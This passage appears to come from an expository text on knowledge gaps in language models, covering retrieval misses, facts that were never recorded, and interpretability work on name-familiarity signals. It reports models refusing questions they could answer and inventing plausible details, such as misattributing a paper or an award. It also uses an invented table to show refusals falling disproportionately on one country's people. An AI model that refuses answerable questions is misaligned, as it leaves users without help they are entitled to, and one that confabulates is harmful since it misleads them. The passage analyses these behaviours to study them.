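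They searched for each entity using related entities as queries. For example, a search for Romanesque architecture should find St Martin's, a Romanesque church. They mixed the opening paragraph of the church's article with those of 799 other entities that had no direct link to the query, and checked whether the church ranked in the top 50. An entity's score was the share of its queries that found it.

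One widely used program, Contriever, averaged about 11%, compared with 6% for a random ranking. Newer programs did much better, but each still persistently missed some entities. The researchers could partly predict an entity's score from its embedding alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78, so the misses are not entirely random.

The test is harsher than ordinary use, because someone asking about St Martin's would normally name it. It also does not prove that search software misses rare entities more often, since the score depends on where an entity's embedding lies, not on how many documents mention it. Kandpal and colleagues' BM25 result is more direct evidence on rarity, although the effect was mild.

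Taghavi and colleagues also tried adding background from Wikipedia to documents that mentioned entities they had identified as at high risk of being missed. They indexed the longer versions beside the originals. On a 100-point measure of how high the relevant documents rank, the average score across eight programs rose by 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 for the top ten. The method needs a reference text about each entity, so it cannot help those without one.

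### Facts that nobody has written down

Searching cannot help when nobody has recorded the information. If a government has never surveyed fertility in a district, the figure is missing from both the web and the training corpus. Searching could help with text in a language such as Chichewa by finding documents that the training corpus left out, provided that the search engine has indexed them and the model can read them.

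Counts are harder to correct than single facts. In the earlier example of two provinces with the same number of accidents, even a perfect search of the newspapers would find more accidents in the province that the press covers more closely. The model would need an official register, or an estimate of how many accidents each province's press leaves out.

### How a model recognises a name

If a model has not stored a fact and cannot find it, the best reply is to decline, which requires some internal sign that the fact is missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked for such a sign in Gemma 2 models, using a method that splits a network's activity into simpler components. They found some components that were active for films, songs, cities and basketball players the model knew about, and others that were active for unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened an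 "unfamiliar" component, the model refused to answer questions about entities it knew. When they strengthened a "familiar" one, it invented details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that favour declining to answer are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan played basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person.

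A partly familiar name can suppress a model's refusal even when the model can't recall an answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. It had learned his name and field, so it gave a plausible guess. A partly learned fact can have the same effect. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of Lin and colleagues' partly trained models named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

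These signals can mislead because they respond to the name rather than to the particular fact being asked about. In the earlier example, few texts state the famous footballer's birthplace, while most mentions of the obscure bishop include his. A model that relies on familiarity would answer about the footballer, perhaps wrongly, and might decline to answer about the bishop even if it had stored the fact.

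### Who receives the refusals

A model that answers only when it recognises a name can also refuse far more questions about one group than about another. The invented example below applies this rule to 100 questions about people from each of two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model has stored | 80 | 30 |
| Names it recognises | 95 | 40 |
| Right answers | 79 | 24 |
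| Wrong answers | 16 | 16 |
| Refusals | 5 | 60 |
| Refusals despite having stored the fact | 1 | 6 |

Without the rule, the model would give 20 wrong answers about country A and up to 70 about country B. The rule prevents most of these errors but leaves 60 questions about country B unanswered. An audit that counted only wrong answers would find no difference between the countries, even though 17% of the answers given about A and 40% of those about B are wrong.

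Shah and colleagues' audit of company revenues found real differences of this kind, with models more often giving no figure for smaller companies.

Developers can leave fewer questions unanswered by having the model search whenever it would otherwise decline. The page-view rule in *When Not to Trust Language Models* was similar, but it used popularity instead of an internal signal to decide when to search. Either method would probably look up the bishop but rely on the model's memory for the footballer. Catching an error about the footballer requires a signal about the fact itself, such as whether the model gives the same birthplace when asked several times in different words.
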